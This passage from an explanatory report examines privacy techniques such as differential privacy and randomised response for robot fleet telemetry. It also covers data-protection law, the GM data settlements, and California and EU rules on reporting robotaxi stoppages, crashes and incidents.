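Secure aggregation reveals the exact total, so the apartment building's problem remains. Preventing it requires some uncertainty in the total itself.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a limit on how much any result can depend on one participant. A calculation M that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one unit's data, and for any set of results S,

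P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is zero, the results are equally likely whatever the unit's data contains, so they reveal nothing about that unit or the rest of the fleet. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, one unit's data can make any result at most three times as likely.

The loss of accuracy depends on where the randomness is added. One option is for a trusted server to hold the true data and count the faulty robots. Changing one robot's data changes that count by at most one, so the server can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 robots, which is small compared with a count of 200. But everyone has to trust the server. In the local version, each robot adds the randomness before it sends anything, so the operator never has the true data,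 but the noise in the count is much larger.

The definition above protects one unit, so a household with three robots has weaker protection, because the data from all three can change the result together. Repeated reports also weaken protection. The standard rule adds their ε values, so 30 daily reports with ε = 1.1 each have a combined ε of 33, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Randomised response

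Randomised response, the best-known local method, is older than the definition. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 so that people could respond to embarrassing survey questions without revealing their true answers. In a fleet, each robot checks whether it has a certain fault, then reports the truth with probability 0.75 and the opposite with probability 0.25. Since 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, this satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3.

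If 2 per cent of 10,000 robots have the fault, the reports will on average look like this:

| | Report a fault | Report no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robots | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy robots | 2,450 | 7,350 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

About 26 per cent of the robots report a fault. The operator knows how often they give the wrong answer, so it can correct for that. If p is the true fault rate and y is the share of robots that report a fault, then

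y = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), so p = (y − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

With y = 0.26, p is 0.02, which is correct. The standard error of y is √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 10,000), or 0.44 percentage points, and dividing by 0.5 gives a standard error for p of about 0.9 points. The operator will usually estimate a rate between 0.3 and 3.7 per cent, which is precise enough to detect an update that raises the rate to 6 per cent, but not one that raises it to 3. Small cohorts give much less precise estimates. With 500 robots, the standard error is about 3.9 points.

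A robot that reports a fault has a 5.8 per cent chance (150 ÷ 2,600) of really having one. If technicians visited every robot that reported a fault, they would make 2,600 visits to find 150 faulty robots and would miss another 50.

No method that meets the definition can avoid this, because a report can multiply the odds that a robot is faulty by at most e^ε, which is 3 here. The odds start at 2 to 98 and can rise to at most 6 to 98, which is the same 5.8 per cent. For a reported fault to be as likely as not to be real, the operator would need e^ε = 49, which means that each robot reports its true state 98 per cent of the time. Such a report gives the owner very little protection. Strong differential privacy therefore lets the operator estimate the fleet's fault rate but not identify the faulty unit, because a report that identified the unit would be the disclosure that the definition rules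 out.

Asking the same robot repeatedly makes a lasting fault easier to detect but weakens the owner's privacy. If the robot makes a new random choice every day, each report of a fault triples the odds that it is faulty. After four such reports in a row, the chance is about 62 per cent, so the operator has nearly identified the faulty robot and the owner has lost most of the privacy. A robot can prevent this by choosing its answer once and repeating it until its true state changes.

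Randomised response also needs far more reports than truthful reporting does. Truthful reports from about 255 randomly chosen robots would estimate the fault rate as precisely as the 10,000 randomised ones. An operator who can persuade a few hundred owners to share real data may expose fewer people for the same information, though volunteers may not represent the fleet.

### Finding the faulty unit anyway

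Operators can limit the conflict by working in two stages. They first collect only anonymous totals. If the estimated fault rate rises more than three standard errors above 2 per cent, to about 4.6 per cent, they ask for identified data. An update that raised the true rate to 6 per cent would trigger this request more than nine times in ten. Operators could send the request to every robot, but only robots with the fault would show it to their owners. If half of the 600 affected owners agreed, engineers would receive 300 detailed logs and nothing from the healthy robots.

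This works for a shared fault but not for a single worn motor, which doesn't show up in the total. For that, the robot has to compare its own readings with the fleet's normal range and alert its owner, who can decide whether to contact the company. That is adequate for a worn brush but not for a battery that may catch fire, because the owner may ignore the message and a fire would also endanger the neighbours. *Humanoid Factors* describes strict differential privacy as technically challenging for rich robot telemetry and suggests using its principle as a design target.

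When there is no time for consent, recorded authorisation can replace it. A named person outside the monitoring team approves access to specified data from specified units for a limited time, and the approval goes into a log that staff can't alter without being detected. The operator should also count refusals, because a supervisor who approves every request adds no protection. If alarms gave staff access to records, the home-robot monitor's precision of 1.8 per cent would mean that nearly all the records they opened belonged to healthy robots. An employee who wanted to look into a particular home could also provoke an alarm, so the person who approves access needs to see the evidence behind the alarm.

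Robotaxis need less of this protection, because the company owns the cars and revealing which one has a bad brake doesn't compromise any household's privacy. The operator can identify the vehicle at once and keep the passengers' names and camera recordings in a separate system, which engineers who repair brakes have no reason to open.

### Private analytics at Apple and Google

Both large phone makers use differential privacy on deployed devices. In April 2025 Apple described how it learns what people request from Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. It checks whether a particular phrase has appeared on phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics, and the phones sometimes send the true result and sometimes a random one. Apple adds enough randomness that it can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages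 and sends numerical representations of them to participating devices. Each device selects the representation most similar to a sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the selection with noise, so the emails never leave the device.

Google has moved much of the work back to the server without asking users to trust its staff. A system it described in March 2025 finds new words that people type on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Phones encrypt the data so that only approved programs in a protected part of the server's processor can read it, and a public log lists those programs. An approved program adds noise once, to the totals, which reduces accuracy far less than adding noise on every phone. Later that year Google applied the design to Recorder, a voice-recording app. A language model inside the protected area sorts transcripts by topic, and only noisy counts leave that area. An operator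 of talking toys could count distress-like language this way, with a formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks. The protection fails if the processor has a security flaw, and the public log helps only if outsiders check it.

Neither company's system can identify a faulty phone, and a threshold of hundreds of users would have hidden the thirteen events in Waymo's July filing. Companies that want to repair individual devices still have to separately collect reports that identify each device.

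### The law in Europe and the United States

The GDPR's Article 5 requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The regulation doesn't cover properly anonymous totals, but it usually covers records kept under a serial number. Bystanders have no contract with the operator, and a robotaxi can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so the operator will usually have to rely on its own legitimate interest and show that this outweighs the bystanders' interests. That is easier to argue for a short clip of a near miss than for months of street video.

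The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and to share it with others, such as an independent repairer. The manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user. The right of access can threaten privacy, because a landlord who owns the vacuum in a rented flat might ask for its records, which describe the tenant. The Act allows the manufacturer to hand over such personal data only if there is a valid ground under the GDPR.

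The United States has no general federal privacy law, so enforcement relies on consumer-protection rules and state laws. The most detailed cases concern General Motors and its OnStar service, which gives directions and summons help after a crash. According to Robinson & Cole's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers' Data* (2026), the states' complaint alleged that GM collected each car's location every three seconds while the ignition was on and linked it to the owner's name and address. GM also recorded hard braking, seat-belt use and late-night driving, and sold the data to brokers, who passed it to insurers. Engadget's *General Motors agrees to pay $220 million* reports that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 drivers that they were not enrolled in the programme.

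An order from the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, bans GM from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency responders. Because the order covers collection as well as sharing, GM can't gather all the data first and decide later how to use it.

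California's $12.75 million settlement with GM, announced in May 2026 and subject to court approval, was the state's first action to enforce data minimisation. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that GM kept driving and location data long after OnStar had used it, then sold it. The settlement gives GM 180 days to delete the driving data it retained, except for limited internal uses or where customers expressly consent.

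In October 2026 GM agreed to pay another $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of affected drivers at nearly 10.3 million. The payment is about $21 per driver, and about eleven times the roughly $20 million GM reportedly made from the sales. Sheppard's *GM's $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026) notes that customers who do not respond to an enrolment notice within ten days now count as having declined OnStar, so more cars will send no data because their owners have declined, actively or by default.

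American restrictions on robots have so far focused on where the machines come from. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which regulates communications equipment, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its list of products that threaten national security. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the evidence for the listing included the exposure of camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of consumer robots. The listing does not limit what a robot made in the United States may record or send.

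## What regulators and outsiders can see

Regulators usually learn what a fleet has done from the company that runs it, which holds the logs and often chooses what to count. That company also suffers most of the harm from publishing bad results, while cities, other road users and competitors get much of the benefit.

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise also paid the state's Public Utilities Commission the maximum penalty of $112,500 for failing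 to provide complete information promptly, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

### How California counts stuck robotaxis

Until 2025 the Commission required no detailed reports about robotaxis that got stuck. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), numbered 24-11-002, introduced a measure called a "stoppage event". A stop counts if the answer to three questions is yes:

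1. Did the vehicle come to a complete stop?
2. Was it unable to proceed without outside assistance?
3. Did the stop last longer than the threshold?

The threshold is two minutes for reports on individual stops and 30 seconds for fleet totals. The clock starts when the vehicle stops, even for an ordinary reason such as a red light, and runs until it moves again. Outside assistance includes advice from remote staff and someone coming to move the car.

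For each two-minute stop, the operator must report the time and coordinates, whether the vehicle blocked a traffic lane or an emergency crew, whether it had a passenger, and how the stop ended. The fleet-wide figures include the average and median time to resolve a stop and the share of vehicles that people had to remove.

This measure was a compromise. The Commission's staff had proposed a report every time a vehicle entered a "minimal risk condition", the low-risk state it adopts after a failure. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, wanted to report only vehicles that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco argued that even reporting every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

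The second question is the hardest to answer. Waymo objects that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the vehicle needed the help it received. A robotaxi that requests permission to cross a dark junction might have crossed anyway a minute later, and no log records what it would have done. The objection is sound, but it also allows the operator to omit stops by deciding that help was unnecessary.

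For the first quarter of 2025, the Commission dropped the second question to give companies time to develop a way of answering it, and required them to report all stops of two minutes or more. Anyone with a vehicle's position data could check this count, though it includes stops in traffic jams. A fall in reported stops after March 2025 may reflect only the change of definition.

Reviewing a random sample would largely answer Waymo's objection. If an expert needs ten minutes per stop, reviewing all 1,593 stops that Waymo logged during the San Francisco blackout would take about 266 hours, while reviewing 200 would take about 33. If the vehicle needed help in 170 of those 200 stops, the total for all 1,593 would probably be between 1,280 and 1,430.

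Operators also file these reports only quarterly, one month after the quarter ends, so the figures for the blackout on 20 December were not due until 1 February. The Commission can ask for data sooner, but the routine reports come too late to help manage an emergency.

### One night, two very different counts

In April 2026 the DMV adopted a narrower measure, "vehicle immobilization". It covers a driverless vehicle that stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Before this, the DMV knew of such incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly.

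The two definitions give very different counts for the blackout. Over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 could have counted as immobilizations. The true number would be lower still, because Waymo's retrievals included vehicles parked out of traffic. A California bill, AB 3061, proposed a different threshold, 180 seconds.

The DMV's measure omits long stops that end when remote staff answer a vehicle's request for guidance, but it has an advantage for detecting shared failures because each report must state whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer were immobilized at once. The Commission's 2024 decision does not list that detail.

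### The dispute over confidentiality

When the Commission created the stoppage measure, it postponed deciding whether the public could see the results. Axios reported that at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the total in a filing, but stated in a footnote that the disclosure did not waive its claim to confidentiality for its quarterly reports or in any other context.

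San Francisco still had no access to the details. SFMTA, writing for the city, asked for the number, duration and location of stops. It wanted city staff and the companies to review this data together to find patterns, such as a robotaxi depot too close to an important emergency facility. It also asked the Commission to reject claims of confidentiality for stops on public roads and to list the data that would be public by default. Without such a list, the city expected a repeat of the more than ten years of litigation over data from ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft.

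Waymo made its fullest case for secrecy in 2022, in a request about its trip records. It argued that competitors could learn from the records about its customers and how fully it used its vehicles, and that detailed trip data could identify riders even without their names. The San Francisco Examiner's *Waymo withholds data on autonomous vehicle taxi service in San Francisco* quotes Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, who agreed that trip data is very sensitive and needs protection from public disclosure.

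These arguments are weaker for stops. Anyone on the pavement can see a stopped robotaxi, and a list of stops without trip numbers or passenger details reveals little about riders. A complete list would still help a competitor, because it would show where Waymo's software performs poorly. But a city needs the same information to plan ambulance routes.

The outcome is hard to predict from earlier disputes. In 2022 someone requested Waymo's application for a driverless permit, which covered its plans for emergencies and descriptions of crashes. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered secret. When the requester objected, the DMV invited Waymo to sue the agency (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo sues state DMV to keep robotaxi safety details secret*, 2022). Waymo won the right to keep some of the material secret (Hawkins, *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret*).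 Ride-hailing companies did worse when the California Public Utilities Commission ordered them to publish trip data. Lyft asked for a rehearing, arguing that the Commission had already found the data to be a trade secret.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft issued in September, covers permits, exemptions and airports but does not list stoppage data among its issues. The companies' quarterly filings may omit vehicle numbers or whole tables while the Commission reviews their claims, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an unofficial tracker. In July 2026, the service workers' union SEIU asked the Commission to make Waymo answer the union's requests for information as part of a formal complaint, and Waymo moved to have the complaint dismissed.

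### Tesla's redacted crash reports

Federal reporting of robotaxi crashes is more open, but companies can keep the most informative part confidential. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It also covers some crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver to stay attentive. Companies may claim confidentiality only for the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash.

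Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to claim confidentiality for every crash description, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla published all 17 descriptions in May 2026. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the secrecy probably made Tesla look worse than it needed to.

The descriptions also revealed that remote drivers were controlling the cars in two of the crashes, which outsiders could not have known before. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that one drove up a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and another hit a barricade at a construction site in January 2026. In both cases, an employee in the car had requested help. Tesla's report on a third crash, in Houston, was its first to record a remote driver in a standard data field. Electrek (2026) found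 that Tesla's other 21 reports left that field blank or listed someone in the car.

If Tesla had filled in that field from the start, anyone could have counted the crashes under remote control without reading the descriptions. Regulators can therefore reduce the harm from redactions by putting important facts in standard fields that companies must complete and can't claim as confidential.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

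Europe's AI Act covers more kinds of device, but its main duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and support monitoring after sale, but for most systems the Act doesn't list the events to record. Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Neither article makes the logs public. Six months of logs would be too little to compare one winter with the next.

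Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 26 requires users to monitor the system and inform the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident.

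The high-risk rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to these dates. Even then, the rules will not cover many of the units in this field. The Act leaves motor vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval law. A talking toy is high-risk only if toy law requires an outside body to assess it and its AI is either a safety component or itself the regulated product.

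The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to more household devices. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, but not vehicles or medical devices that have their own rules. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Azdoufal's access to thousands of DJI vacuums would not by itself have met that test, because he was not malicious.

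In the United States, Part 803 of the federal medical device regulations requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again. A dangerously wrong reading can therefore require a report even if a nurse notices it in time. The regulator, the FDA, can also authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI model, including how the manufacturer will test each change. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for every update within the plan. These rules apply to a companion robot sold to treat depression, but generally not to one sold only for company.

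| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US order, severe robotaxi crashes | Death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an airbag deployed or a vehicle towed | 5 days |
| US order, other robotaxi crashes | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some lesser crashes | 15th of the next month |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
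| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for details, then a final report |
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

China's draft mandatory standard would require a car to cope by itself without communication or remote assistance. Regulators could test this on a closed track by cutting the connection and watching what the car does, without relying on the company's account. But a test of one car would not show what happens when a hundred lose contact together, so regulators would also need a simulation or a test with many cars. A separate Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, requires cars with automated driving to have data recorders, which provide evidence after an accident. Outsiders can use this data only if somebody publishes it, and nobody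 had done so for Wuhan by September 2026.

### What incident reports miss

The American crash order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It probably did not cover the construction-zone incidents that led California to ban Waymo from freeways, because they involved no collisions. Yet the DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of those incidents, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

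Journalists have tried to fill this gap. A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo responds in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that such incidents are largely isolated. Both could be right, because whether hundreds of incidents is a lot depends on how far the vehicles drove. People also film what looks alarming, so a collection of such incidents can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

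California's new rules require companies to report hard braking, one sign of a near miss, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. The California State Assembly notes that this applies only to vehicles with a testing permit, so a commercial service doesn't have to report it. Hard-braking reports would also miss a car that nearly hit a pedestrian without braking.

Police officers can provide evidence that doesn't come from the vehicle's software. In California, they can now write a notice when they see a self-driving vehicle break a traffic law. But the officer leaves the notice in the vehicle, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. If officers also sent the DMV a copy directly, it could check that no notices had gone missing.

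Crash counts are hard to interpret without the distance driven. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed once every 57,000 miles. The estimate is based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, but that distance is an extrapolation from paid miles in Tesla's earnings report. If the cars also drove another 800,000 miles without paying passengers, the crash rate would be half as high. Even if 800,000 miles were exactly right, chance alone means that 14 crashes would be consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. California's new rules require companies to report total miles, which will remove the uncertainty about distance but not the uncertainty due to chance.

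The number of reported crashes can also fall without the roads getting safer, because reporting rules change. In 2025, as Consumer Reports pointed out, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious consequence was that the car needed towing. NHTSA also found that companies had sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse, and it is working with them to correct the records.

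Some problems show up only in combined data from several companies. Suppose five operators buy the same camera, and each normally has four faults a month. A bad batch raises this to seven. For one operator, the increase is only 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Together, the five operators go from 20 faults to 35, an increase of more than three standard deviations. But nobody can do this calculation if each company keeps its figures to itself.

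### Remedies and objections

Waymo and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told the California Public Utilities Commission that data on routine stops could mislead the public. The Commission called the concern premature because it could decide later what to publish and in what form. Stop counts alone can mislead. If one operator has 100 stops in a million kilometres and another has 30 in 100,000, the first has more stops but a third of the rate. Publishing the distances with the counts would prevent this mistake, as would withholding the counts.

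Waymo says its vehicles are involved in 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Outsiders can check this claim only if they know which crashes and miles the company counted. Common definitions would make such checks much easier, and they cost less than most other remedies because companies already collect the data. Agencies would have to agree on the definitions, and California's two regulators have not done so for stopped vehicles. The definitions also need to rely on things people can observe, such as how long a vehicle stopped and whether remote staff responded, which are easier to verify than whether it needed help.

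Even with good definitions, a regulator has to trust the company's counting unless someone compares it with the original logs. An independent auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement, which would address much of the objection about trade secrets. The auditor should check the stops the company left out as well as those it reported. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen omitted stops should have counted, and the company omitted 4,000, it probably missed about 200. But a company that pays its auditor can replace it, so a regulator should choose the auditor or at least approve the choice. The auditor also needs evidence that nobody edited the logs, such as hash-chain codes stored outside the company.

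Some regulators already have the power to inspect the data themselves. California law lets staff of the state's Public Utilities Commission inspect the records of passenger carriers. The DMV can demand information about risky driving through "Preliminary Information Notices", according to Inside Global Tech. In Europe, Article 21 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give authorities access to the logs the providers control when the authorities make a reasoned request.

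Access to data is of little use to a regulator without staff to examine it. In the debate over the Commission's reporting rules, robotaxi companies questioned whether its staff could analyse more frequent reports. San Francisco, on the opposite side, had raised a similar doubt in an earlier filing, in which SFMTA complained that the Commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents of driverless vehicles interfering with the city's streets but did not investigate them. A live feed of every vehicle's position would make this problem worse. It would also put the movements of thousands of passengers in another database that an attacker could breach. For most purposes, a regulator could instead receive regular totals and request detailed logs when a total looks wrong.

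Pooling incident data would help detect faults that several companies share. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers, and it removes identifying details before publishing them. Because NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules, people have less reason to hide their mistakes from it. A similar body for robots and robotaxis could report, without naming the operators, that a particular camera fails in heavy rain. Competitors would still learn something, and removing the name wouldn't hide a company's identity in a city with only one robotaxi company.

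The number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to send them, so a company with many reports may have dangerous vehicles or an honest safety department. Regulators can use these reports to discover new kinds of fault, but to compare companies they also need mandatory counts based on the same definitions, along with each fleet's distance or hours of operation.
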